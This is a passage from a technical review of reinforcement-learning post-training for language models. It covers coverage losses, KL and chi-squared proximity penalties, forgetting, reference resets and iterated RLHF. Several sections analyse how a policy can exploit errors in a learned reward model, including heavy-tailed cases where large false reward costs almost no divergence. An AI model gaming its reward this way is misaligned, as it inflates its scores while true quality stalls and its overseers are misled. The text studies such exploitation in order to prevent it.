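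The wrong answers are better evidence that training changed how the models handled these problems. More than 99% of the failed attempts ended normally with a final answer, and a single wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of them. On equally hard problems that the models still solved, the most common wrong answer made up 32%. In about half the cases, the repeated answer was also the starting model's most common mistake. An earlier test of ProRL at 16,000 tokens found 22 such problems, and the model still failed on 13 of them after 4,352 attempts.

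Chen Yang then took nine problems that ProRL persistently failed, gave it the opening of a correct solution generated by its starting model, and let it continue. ProRL never reached the right answer in 288 attempts when given the first 128 tokens, and reached it 17.2% of the time when given 4,096 tokens, close to the whole solution. On another problem, a trained model gave the same wrong answer in 125 of 128 attempts. In some of its reasoning, the model identified the detail that leads to the correct answer, then discarded it.

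Other problems of the same difficulty became much easier. Among the problems that the starting model had solved exactly once in 128 attempts, those that the trained models still solved had a median success rate seven times as high as before. This figure excludes the problems they never solved, so it overstates the typical improvement. A model can therefore get better at hard problems on average while becoming almost unable to solve a few of them.

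### Finishing, reliability and reach

The tests so far compare models over many attempts, but companies usually report the gain on a single attempt. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) splits that gain into three parts. *Finishing* comes from completing more answers within the token limit. *Reliability* comes from being right more often in the answers that are completed. *Reach* is the trained model's score on problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the starting model's score on problems that the trained model finished eight times and got wrong every time.

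She or he read 20 released models this way, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, on physics and mathematics.

At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, which answers often reached, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. The starting models could recover most of this without training if they had more tokens. On problems where the trained models gained most from finishing within 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% at that limit and the starting models scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80% on the same problems.

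Sixteen of the 20 models had starting models that nearly always finished within the limit used in training. For these 16, reliability added an average of 3.2 points on physics, and finishing added only 0.2. Reach was small throughout, averaging 0.3 points on the main physics set and never exceeding 2.1 on any of the four sets of problems.

Shan Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. The starting model got 56 more attempts at each of 121 of them and solved 87. Another 22 were no longer solved by the trained model alone when both models tried again, and 9 depended on the form of the answer, such as an option letter, which left 3. Two of the other 23 problems also held up, so 5 of the original 144 remained successes for the trained model alone.

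This is a strict standard for novelty. A problem that the starting model solves once in 64 attempts does not count as new, though a user who asks once would rarely see it solved. Reach also leaves out problems where the starting model was never right but left some attempts unfinished, and these accounted for between a tenth and a third of the gain. Even so, the result fits the other evidence that these models mostly became better at using abilities their starting models already had.

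### A trained model that went much further

In *AuxSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report a clear exception. They trained models to write formal specifications in the proof language Lean. A formal specification states exactly what a program's output must satisfy. They first fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 19,500 examples, then applied reinforcement learning. This raised its single-attempt success rate on 300 test problems from 18.7% to 65.7%.

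The fine-tuned starting model showed no sign of catching up with the trained model. It solved 85.7% of the problems within 256 attempts, while the trained model solved 88.2% within eight. Over 256 attempts, the trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved.

Language models judged whether each specification matched its problem, so the reward was partly learned and some of the 33 successes may be mistakes that the judges accepted. Experts reviewed 100 accepted specifications and confirmed 90. Errors at that rate would remove about three of the 33 successes, far too few to cancel a lead of 33 to 1. The model also improved from 57.3% to 91.9% on a separate benchmark that compares each specification with an expert-written reference.

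Partial credit probably helped. A specification earned some reward for compiling and more for passing later checks, even if it failed overall. In 37% of the groups of attempts at writing specifications, no attempt passed every check, so the model would have learned nothing from them under an all-or-nothing reward. With partial credit, rewards still differed within 87.9% of those groups. In up to 40% of each training batch, the model also had to repair its own failed attempts. The accompanying error messages or judges' comments gave it information it had not produced itself.

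The fine-tuned model was also new to the task, so it probably had more left to learn than a model already trained extensively on competition mathematics. Whatever the reason, reinforcement learning can take a model well beyond what its starting point achieves in hundreds of attempts.

### How much of the confinement comes from the penalty?

Coverage can shrink with no penalty at all. Yue and colleagues removed the KL term when they compared six training algorithms, and it was in this set-up that pass@256 fell as training went on. All six left a similar gap between what the trained model achieved in one attempt and what the starting model achieved in 256. Wu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and it lost more questions than it gained on four of six benchmarks. (It gained more than it lost on the other two.)

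In one experiment, Yue and colleagues found that adding a penalty with β at 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The formula for the optimal policy does not predict this drop, because such a weak penalty rules out only extremely improbable answers. If the drop is not due to chance, it must come from how the penalty changes the course of training. One comparison at one setting is not enough to show that penalties generally reduce coverage.

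Chen Yang ran a more controlled comparison. Each version started from the same Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Four used GRPO, with different numbers of attempts per problem or a weaker penalty, and one learned by imitating written solutions. All of them then faced 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at the hardest:

| Training | β | Falls behind the starting model at | Problems ahead or behind at k = 4,096 |
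|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 4 attempts | 0.001 | k = 214 | 10 behind |
| GRPO, 4 attempts | 0.0001 | k = 216 | 14 behind |
| GRPO, 8 attempts | 0.001 | k = 178 | 17 behind |
| GRPO, 16 attempts | 0.001 | k = 234 | 16 behind |
| Imitating solutions | none | never | 24 ahead |

Weakening the penalty tenfold made almost no difference. The losses were small, at most 17 problems in 3,000, and only the version with 8 attempts met the full standard for a crossover. The imitating model's lead at 4,096 attempts was statistically clear.

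None of these experiments tested a strong penalty, so they provide only limited evidence about learned rewards. At β = 0.1, the top of the usual range for preference training, a new answer that earns 1 more than a familiar one remains less likely than the familiar one unless its probability under the reference is at least about one in 22,000. A penalty that strong could well confine a model. At the strengths used in these mathematics experiments, something other than the penalty must be the main constraint.

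### Learning only from its own attempts

On-policy sampling probably stops a trained model from finding answers that its starting point almost never produces. Algorithms such as GRPO learn only from answers that the model itself produces, so they cannot reward a good answer that never appears. Suppose a correct answer has a probability of one in a million. Only about one in 125,000 groups of eight attempts would contain it. When all eight attempts fail and earn the same reward, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from, so the group does not push the model towards the correct answer. Sampling therefore excludes such an answer long before a KL penalty with a coefficient (β) of 0.001 would.

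An experiment by Shan Yang shows the same limit. Training an 8-billion-parameter model repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems raised its success rate on them from 10% to 28%, but its success rate on 293 other hard problems did not change. Reward improved the model's performance on a problem only after the model had solved that problem at least once.

Training on outside solutions avoids this limit, because the model can learn from an answer it would never have found on its own. Wu and colleagues compared a model trained with DAPO to one trained to imitate solutions, using the same starting model and problems. The imitating model lost no coverage overall on any of the six benchmarks. On one benchmark, the DAPO model scored higher with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%) but lower with 256 (55.1% against 66.9%). The ARMOR experiments support the same conclusion, since adding back one correct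 answer per problem prevented a collapse.

However, imitation and reinforcement learning differ in more than where the answers come from. In Chen Yang's experiment, imitation raised pass@1 by 12 points, about half as much as GRPO did, and smaller changes may do less damage. If sampling is the obstacle, drawing more attempts per problem during training should also help. Yue and colleagues found that going from 8 attempts to 32 raised pass@k only slightly, and the starting model still overtook the trained one. This is only weak evidence against the sampling explanation, because four times as many attempts would still rarely produce an answer with a probability of one in a million.

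Sampling better explains why a model fails to gain new answers than why it loses old ones. The losses probably come from training on other problems. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that if a model draws on a fixed set of strategies, and each strategy is the only way to solve some problem, then any rise in average success must make some problem harder for the model. The proof assumes that the model uses the same mixture of strategies for every problem. A real model can learn to use algebra on one problem and geometry on another, so its average success can rise without any problem becoming harder.

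Dropping a weak penalty therefore does not free a model from its starting point. To find answers that the starting model almost never gives, developers need another source of information, such as outside solutions, partial credit or feedback on failed attempts. With a learned reward, searching for rare answers would also turn up exploits.

### New mathematics in 2026

Whatever limits these small models, the strongest AI systems have produced new mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about the unit distance problem. Paul Erdős posed this problem in 1946, asking how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers judged that no earlier AI proof had come close to the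 standard of this one.

More results soon followed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a construction of non-sofic groups, algebraic structures whose existence had been a central open question, and a theorem about repeated quantum games. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) recalls spending a couple of years on the latter topic as a graduate student. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used an Anthropic model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes how an OpenAI model settled the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

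These results were new to mathematicians, but they may still have been within reach of the model that training started from. Greater reliability alone can produce discoveries. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps, and a starting model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the model completes the proof 37% of the time without having learned any new kind of step. The log-ratio between the two models' probabilities for the whole proof is 9.5 nats, so a penalty with β at 0.001 would reduce the reward by less than 0.01.

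Nobody seems to have published how often the starting models behind these discoveries could have found the same proofs, or what proximity penalty, if any, the companies used in training. The discoveries are therefore not evidence either that penalties are harmless or that removing them made the proofs possible.

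## What does the proximity penalty protect, and how well?

Developers use a proximity penalty to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward, to keep training stable, and to preserve skills the model already had. A penalty can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For instance, a model can forget how to write code without exploiting its reward. There is good evidence that a penalty beats unlimited training against a flawed reward, but much less evidence that it beats stopping training sooner.

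### The penalty and early stopping

An influential early test came from Gao and colleagues, again with their "gold" reward model as the judge. It had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies that learned from its judgements had between 3 million and 3 billion. Besides choosing the best of n replies, they trained models against the proxies with reinforcement learning. The gold score then followed the curve

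R(d) = d·(a − b·log d)

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. To test the penalty, Gao and colleagues varied its weight while keeping the model and the proxy the same. All the runs followed roughly the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, and a larger penalty only made them settle at an earlier point on it, much as stopping early would. At a given divergence, the penalised runs earned more proxy reward but no higher gold scores, so the extra reward did not reflect better replies.

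On this evidence, choosing β is like choosing when to stop, and a developer who cannot measure true quality has to guess either way. Improving the reward model helps more because it changes the curve. In these experiments, larger proxies had about the same a but a smaller b. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36, after 7.4 nats. Reducing b to 1/3 raises the peak to 2.46 and moves it to 55 nats.

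Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update can move the model from a recent version of itself. This limit seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty did, and they could not explain why.

They also found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Choosing the best of 60,000 replies produces a divergence of only about 10 nats, while reinforcement learning needs far more for a similar improvement. Some changes to a model add divergence without affecting quality, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour. A limit that is safe for one method may therefore be far too loose for another.

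In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that use no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against summaries written by people. As the permitted divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' curve fitted them well. With the loosest limits, models did best a quarter of the way through one pass over the data. Larger models were less prone to the decline, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

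A tight limit did not remove the biases in the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model's implicit reward tracked the length of a reply more closely under small KL budgets. They suggest that a model with little room to change relies on simple features such as length. The penalty may then keep the model close to its reference while most of the change it allows goes into longer replies.

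All three methods include the reference in their training objective, so this study had no unpenalised runs. It confirms that too much divergence does harm but does not test whether a penalty works better than early stopping.

### When a small divergence allows a huge false reward

A KL limit can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a policy can then earn arbitrarily high false reward with arbitrarily little divergence.

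Suppose that the reference gives a reply whose score is inflated by more than t with probability 1/t³. A new policy raises that probability to 10/t and otherwise leaves the reference's proportions alone. Its average learned reward rises by at least 10, since it collects more than t with probability 10/t. If p is the new probability of an inflated reply and q the old one, the divergence is

p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

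| Score inflated by more than | Probability under the reference | Probability under the new policy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats |

The policy can keep its false reward while moving closer to the reference by exploiting larger errors less often. With β = 0.1, the penalty in the last row is 0.00003, compared with a reward of at least 10. Increasing β doesn't prevent this, because for any β there is a large enough error to exploit. True quality hardly changes because the policy almost always behaves like the reference.

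Light tails give a very different result. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by m requires at least m²/2 nats. An increase of 10 therefore requires at least 50 nats, and a limit of 0.15 nats allows an increase of at most 0.55.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as β falls towards zero. This result depends on independence. In one of their examples, the reward model is exact for unusually good or bad replies but noisy for mediocre ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, yet nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre replies.

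They examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which kind of tail real reward models have. Scores for 16,000 passages written by a Llama model looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for random text. The larger model's scores for random text were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring strings found none worth exploiting. The best was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and add only about 0.02 to the average reward.

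This makes the heavy-tailed failure look unlikely for those two models, though a stronger search might find larger errors. Capping the reward rules this failure out, because a policy scored between 0 and 1 cannot gain much from a reply it seldom gives. But an exploit can still score as high as the best honest answer. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though heavy tails seem uncommon. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on quality, so the replies that reward models overrate most may tend to be bad.

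### Chi-squared penalties

Another remedy is to change the penalty. InferenceTimePessimism penalises the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of π/π_ref over the new policy's outputs, minus 1. It grows with the probability ratio, whereas KL divergence grows only with the ratio's logarithm. In the table above, the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats, but the chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 to 100 million.

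It also comes with a simple guarantee. Let e(y) be the learned reward minus the true reward. The false reward that a policy gains over the reference is

E_π[e] − E_ref[e] = E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)·e] ≤ √(χ²·Var_ref(e))

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and Var_ref(e) is the variance of the errors on the reference's outputs. If those errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the chi-squared divergence is 4, the false gain is at most 0.2. The bound holds even for heavy-tailed errors, as long as their variance is finite. A developer can estimate that variance by having people check a sample of the reference's outputs, although a small sample may miss the rare, very large errors that matter most.

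Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a version that uses r, the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the reference's outputs. With both rewards measured in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (learned gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r

If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a gain of 0.9 in the learned reward guarantees a gain of at least 0.375 in the true reward, but a gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any improvement. The penalty should be stronger when the learned reward is less reliable.

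*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to DPO with a one-line change, replacing the logarithm of π/π_ref with the ratio plus its logarithm. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, this stops any reply from becoming more than roughly 11 times as likely as under the reference, compared with about 22,000 times under a KL penalty. The paper proves that, with a suitable β, the method's shortfall against any rival policy shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C measures how poorly the reference covers that rival. Earlier guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, which the reference may barely cover at all.

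The guarantee assumes that rewards are bounded, and its constant grows exponentially with their range. The best β also depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know. Like InferenceTimePessimism, the method suppresses rare good answers as well as exploits.

### Training with and without a penalty

In one experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a chatbot against a small reward model and used a larger one as the "true" reward. In another, a controller gave insulin to simulated patients with diabetes. The true reward was the patients' health, while the flawed reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin.

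| Training | Chatbot, true reward | Insulin, true reward (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | same as above | −47.6 |

Training without a penalty was disastrous in both cases. With a KL penalty, the chatbot ended slightly better than its reference. Xu and colleagues' summarisation experiment showed a similar contrast. So a penalty can prevent severe exploitation of a learned reward. But these results are from finished runs, and an unpenalised run that stopped early might have done as well. The table also shows the best penalty weight for each method, which a developer would find harder to identify without access to the true reward. The chi-squared penalty's lead for the chatbot is small compared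 with the variation between runs.

The larger reward model was also imperfect. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could exploit it too with enough optimisation, so they did not train the chatbot on it directly.

The insulin results show a weakness of penalising each action separately. A controller that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the reference's choices, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. This usual penalty prevented disaster but brought no improvement. The most successful penalty compared how often each policy reached each combination of situation and action, so it counted the drift in glucose as a departure from the reference. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but they can differ for agents that act over many steps in a changing environment.

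### Stability in agent training

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the usual KL penalty in *GUI-Libra* on agents that operate phone apps and websites from screenshots. They trained the agents on recorded demonstrations, and most of an action's reward came from matching the recorded one. A match is reliable evidence that an action is good, but a mismatch is not reliable evidence that it is bad, because the recording might show a person opening a page through a menu when a search box would also have worked.

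Yang and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, with and without a small penalty. The training reward rose about equally in both cases. Without the penalty, however, the models' outputs soon lost much of their variety, and test performance later fell while the reward kept rising. With the penalty, variety and performance were steadier. The 3-billion-parameter model scored as follows:

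| β | Live phone tasks completed | Recorded steps correct, one attempt | Recorded steps correct, four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.7% | 49.8% | 58.0% |
| 0.001 | 25.2% | 55.8% | 65.8% |
| 0.01 | 21.7% | 51.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.05 | 20.0% | 49.8% | 66.1% |

The percentages for live tasks fit a test of 115 tasks, so the best setting completed only four more tasks than training without a penalty. The benefit was clearer when the model had four attempts at each recorded step, with every penalised version scoring at least 6.8 points higher than the unpenalised one. In Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiment, by contrast, a weak penalty worsened performance over many attempts.

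The penalty also seemed to make tests on recorded steps a better guide to live performance. Running an agent in live apps is slow, so developers would like to use these tests to choose between versions. Across versions saved during training, the correlation between recorded and live scores was 0.89 with a penalty and 0.63 without one (the rank correlations were 0.83 and 0.53). But the reported significance levels imply only about 14 versions in each group. By a standard test, a gap this large between the first two correlations would arise by chance about 11% of the time, and versions from the same training run are not independent, which weakens the evidence further.

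Yang and colleagues explain the difference with a lower bound on the chance of completing a task:

success ≥ 1 − H·C·(1 − M − V)

H is the number of steps, M is the chance of matching the recorded action, and V is the chance of choosing another action that also works. C is the largest ratio, across all screens, of how often the agent reaches a screen to how often that screen appears in the recordings. For a ten-step task with M + V at 0.98, the bound guarantees 80% success if C is 1, 60% if C is 2 and nothing if C is 5. Tests on recorded steps measure only M, so they predict success best when C and V stay roughly constant. Limiting divergence limits how much both can change.

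The proof is too loose to predict the size of the effect. With ten steps, a divergence of 0.01 nats on each screen and the rarest screen making up one in 1,000 of the recordings, it allows C to rise by about 1,400. The training curves are better evidence that the penalty helped, and they support using it for stability when a reward marks many good actions as wrong. A learned reward that overrates bad replies is a different problem, although the reward and true performance diverged in a similar way.

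### Drift and forgotten skills

Training a model on a new task often damages its performance on old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with imitation of written answers. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested them on unrelated skills such as general knowledge and programming. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning lost little of their old performance, while imitation often did substantial damage, especially after training on mathematics.

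Shenfeld and colleagues used a small image classifier, which they could train to completion many times, to find out what predicts forgetting. They first trained it to recognise clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many different sets of answers were equally good. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. The KL divergence from the original classifier, measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), whichever training method they used. The size of the change in the network's weights accounted for at most 58%. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

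"RL's Razor" tested whether drift from the original model causes forgetting or only correlates with it. The paper worked out which correct digit labels would require the least drift, then trained a small classifier to imitate them. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which is fairly strong evidence that drift affects forgetting more than the choice of algorithm does, at least in that classifier.

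Reinforcement learning tends to drift less because it trains on the model's own answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, when correct answers earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, an idealised version converges on the always-correct policy closest to the starting model. If every policy is available, that policy keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. A model that starts out right half the time then needs to move only log 2, or 0.69 nats.

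None of these reinforcement learning runs had a KL penalty, so the experiments show that drift predicts forgetting and can stay small without a penalty, but they do not show how much a penalty would help. Forward KL divergence predicted forgetting best, while the usual penalty limits reverse KL divergence. In the classifier, the two predicted forgetting almost equally well, at 96% and 93%, but in the ARMOR experiments a stronger penalty reduced the reverse divergence much more than the forward one.

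*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* uses a simplified case to explain why imitation can destroy old behaviour. Suppose a model gives a share w of its outputs to an old behaviour and the rest to a new one, and the two never overlap. If it trains only on examples of the new behaviour, its loss includes the term log(1/(1 − w)), which is smallest when w is zero. Training therefore removes the old behaviour even if the model had learned it perfectly. Mixing in old examples prevents this. If they make up 10% of the data, the loss is smallest when w is 10%. A reverse KL objective also keeps the old behaviour, provided its target includes it.

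A penalty probably matters more when the reward is learned than when it comes from a pass-or-fail check. Once every answer passes a check, all the rewards are equal and further change gains nothing. A learned reward nearly always scores some replies slightly above others, so training can keep changing the model, as it did in Xu and colleagues' unpenalised run. A penalty that prevented such a large drift would probably also preserve some old skills.

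A model can drift very little and still exploit its reward. Raising the probability of the earlier exploit C from one in a million to one in 100 would add only about 0.01 nats of forward KL divergence, so the model could keep nearly all its old skills.

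## Can the reference move as the model improves?

A developer can periodically replace the reference policy with the current model, which returns the KL penalty to zero. Between these reference resets, the model stays close to its latest starting point, but the changes add up, so it can move further from the original. According to Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, the training of DeepSeek-R1, ProRL and the Kimi models all included some version of these resets. They also give the most careful argument for resets, which starts with a way that ordinary training can go wrong.

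### How training loses a good answer

Huang and colleagues measure a model's *response coverage* by the average number of attempts it needs to produce an optimal answer, one with the highest available reward. If a model produces an optimal answer one time in six, its coverage is 6, and best-of-n sampling would find it quickly. During training, however, the samples come from a model that keeps changing, and that model can become less likely to produce an optimal answer even while its average reward rises. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse.

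Their illustration has 102 possible answers. The best has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/16. A good one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 1/3. The other 100 have a reward of 0 and share the remaining probability. The average reward is 0.33, so the best answer has an advantage of 0.67 and the good one 0.47. The push that Sinha and colleagues describe, advantage times probability, is 0.04 for the best answer and 0.16 for the good one, so the good answer gains probability faster. Once the model gives the good answer nearly every time, the average reward is close to 0.8. The best answer still has an advantage of 0.2, but its probability is now so small that progress almost stops. The calculation uses exact gradients, so sampling noise doesn't cause this.

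Huang and colleagues prove that the collapse can be extreme, using a similar example. The best answer starts with a probability of one in six, and the second-best answer's reward is 3ε lower, where ε is how close to the maximum reward the developer wants to get. With ε = 0.0001, the best answer's probability falls below one in 10 billion before it recovers, and training takes at least 57 billion steps at the highest learning rate the theorem allows. This holds for any KL penalty with a fixed reference. With no penalty, the proven minimum number of steps is far larger.

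But the runner-up's reward in that example is 0.9997, so the enormous delay is in gaining the last 0.0003 of reward, which is probably much less than the error in any learned reward. At ε = 0.01, the same formula guarantees almost nothing. The theorem shows that a good starting model doesn't guarantee efficient training, but it doesn't show that training usually stalls this badly.

### Strong penalties, short steps

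A fixed reference fails to prevent the collapse because its penalty has to be weak. If a developer in the 102-answer example sets β to 1.28 and keeps the original model as the reference, the optimal policy gives the best answer only 10% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.47. For the optimal policy to earn 0.99, β can be no higher than about 0.04, and a penalty that weak has little effect until the best answer is already rare.

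With resets, the developer can keep β at 1.28. The first round raises the probability of the best answer from 6% to 10%, the next round starts from there, and after about 30 rounds the average reward passes 0.99. Each round's target is close to the current model, so the probability of the best answer never gets small enough to stall progress. In Huang and colleagues' runs, training with a fixed reference and a weak penalty took 7,364 steps to reach 0.99. With the strong penalty, it took 2,911 steps when they reset the reference every 100 steps, and 520 when they reset it every 10.

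If training solved every round exactly, the average reward after T rounds would fall short of the maximum by at most

β·log(C)/T

where C is the starting model's response coverage, and optimal answers would never become rarer. Real training solves each round only approximately, so the main theorem sets a tolerance. Each round's result must be within 1/(64·C·T²·log(eT)) nats of that round's exact solution. The shortfall is then at most β·log(2C)/T, and for most prompts every model along the way gives an optimal answer at least half as often as the starting model did.

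With C = 6, β = 1 and 100 rounds, the theorem guarantees that the shortfall is at most 0.025 and that coverage is preserved on at least 79% of prompts. But the tolerance is about 0.00000005 nats, which is very hard to meet. Huang and colleagues prove that gradient steps can meet it, but only for a simplified kind of model, which adjusts weights on fixed features and whose reward is a weighted sum of the same features. The number of steps and samples in that proof grows in proportion to C, so learning an answer with a probability of one in a million still takes a very large number of both.

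Some training methods reset the reference as part of the algorithm. The Kimi models are trained by fitting β·log(π/π_t) to each answer's reward minus the average reward, where π_t is the model at the start of the round. Huang and colleagues prove that this also preserves coverage in the simplified setting. However, subtracting the plain average biases each round towards π_t, so their proof requires a stronger penalty and more rounds. Online versions of DPO sample from the current model but still compare it with the original model, so the collapse can still occur.

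Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round, while the theorem requires solving each round accurately. ProRL used resets and still lost more questions than it gained in tests by Wu and colleagues. ProRL's training almost certainly didn't meet the theorem's conditions, so this result doesn't contradict the theorem, but it does show that resetting the reference doesn't guarantee keeping coverage.

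### What resets give up

Resets also remove the limit on how far the model can go. Let π_0 be the original model and suppose the reward stays the same. An exact first round gives π_1 ∝ π_0·exp(r/β). The second takes π_1 as its reference and multiplies by the same factor again, and after n rounds

π_n(y) ∝ π_0(y)·exp(n·r(y)/β)

This is exactly the policy that one round would give with a penalty of β/n. For the familiar answer A, the rare good answer B and the exploit C, five rounds at β = 0.1 therefore have the same result as one round at β = 0.02:

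| Rounds at β = 0.1 | Same as one round at | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | KL from previous model | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 99.97% | 0.015% | 0.015% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 95.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 13.3% | 43.4% | 43.4% | 2.36 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.1% | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.14 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 0.02 | under 0.001% | 50% | 50% | 0.001 | 13.1 |

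Over the five rounds, the penalty applies to only 2.7 nats in total, although the model ends up 13.1 nats from the original. As before, the average true value stays at 0.5.

Quantilisers lose their guarantee in the same way. If three run in sequence at q = 0.1, each using the previous one's output as its base distribution, the third chooses from the top thousandth of the original distribution. An action can be 1,000 times as likely as it was under that distribution, so the bound on expected harm is 1,000 times the original expected harm. After six quantilisers, B and C each have a probability of one half.

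Resets therefore help a model reach the highest-scoring answers its starting point can produce, whether or not the scores are accurate. This is useful when the scores come from a sound mechanical check. With a learned reward, the number of rounds controls how far the model moves from its starting point, as β did before, and the developer has to limit it for the same reason. New information about the reward can make later rounds safer, and the pauses between rounds are a natural time to collect it.

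### New comparisons between rounds

In the example, the original model would produce C about once in a million answers, so raters would almost certainly never see it. After two rounds, a sample of 1,000 answers would contain about 21 copies of B and 21 of C. Raters could then compare them, and a reward model trained on their choices could score C correctly before C made up most of the model's answers. This is the reasoning behind iterated RLHF, in which developers alternate between training the model and collecting comparisons of its latest outputs.

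In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this cycle with a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model stood in for the human raters. In each round, it compared pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions, and Wolf and colleagues trained a new proxy reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, on these comparisons.

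In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the model was more than about 200 nats from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at those distances. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, though the gains levelled off after the third and some overoptimisation remained at the end.

Training the proxy on all the comparisons so far worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats, so some of the improvement came from having more data. But proxies trained on only the newest 1,000 instructions also did much better than the first round's proxy, which was trained on just as many. Collecting comparisons of the model's current outputs evidently helps too.

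Combining reward models was less useful. Averaging the proxies from all rounds did no better than using the latest one, though with the larger proxies, taking the lowest score came close to training on all the data.

Wolf and colleagues also varied where each round of training started, and going back to the original model every time was the most reliable choice. When they continued from the latest model instead, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Starting partway between the previous round's starting point and its result gave steady improvement, but the scores didn't reach those from restarting at the original model, and the worst runs didn't recover.

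The formula for repeated rounds suggests one reason. If the reward changes from round to round, the result of continuing is

π_n(y) ∝ π_0(y)·exp((r_1(y) + … + r_n(y))/β)

so the model keeps the effects of every earlier reward model's errors. Two rounds at β = 0.1 in which C scores 0.5 more than A make C about 22,000 times as likely relative to A. It then takes two more rounds, with C correctly scored 0.5 below A, to undo this. Starting again from π_0 applies only the latest reward. Real training can do worse than the formula, because a model that has stopped producing B gives raters no examples of B to compare. Wolf and colleagues partly blame such a loss of variety for the failed runs.

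This evidence weakens the case for always moving the reference forward. It might be sensible to reset the reference while the reward model stays the same, and to return to the original model whenever a reward model trained on new comparisons replaces the old one. Neither Wolf and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested this. The experiment provides little evidence about the strength of the penalty, since β was only 0.0001, and the models were small. A gold model also gives consistent labels for free, whereas people disagree, cost money and may all be fooled by the same exploit.

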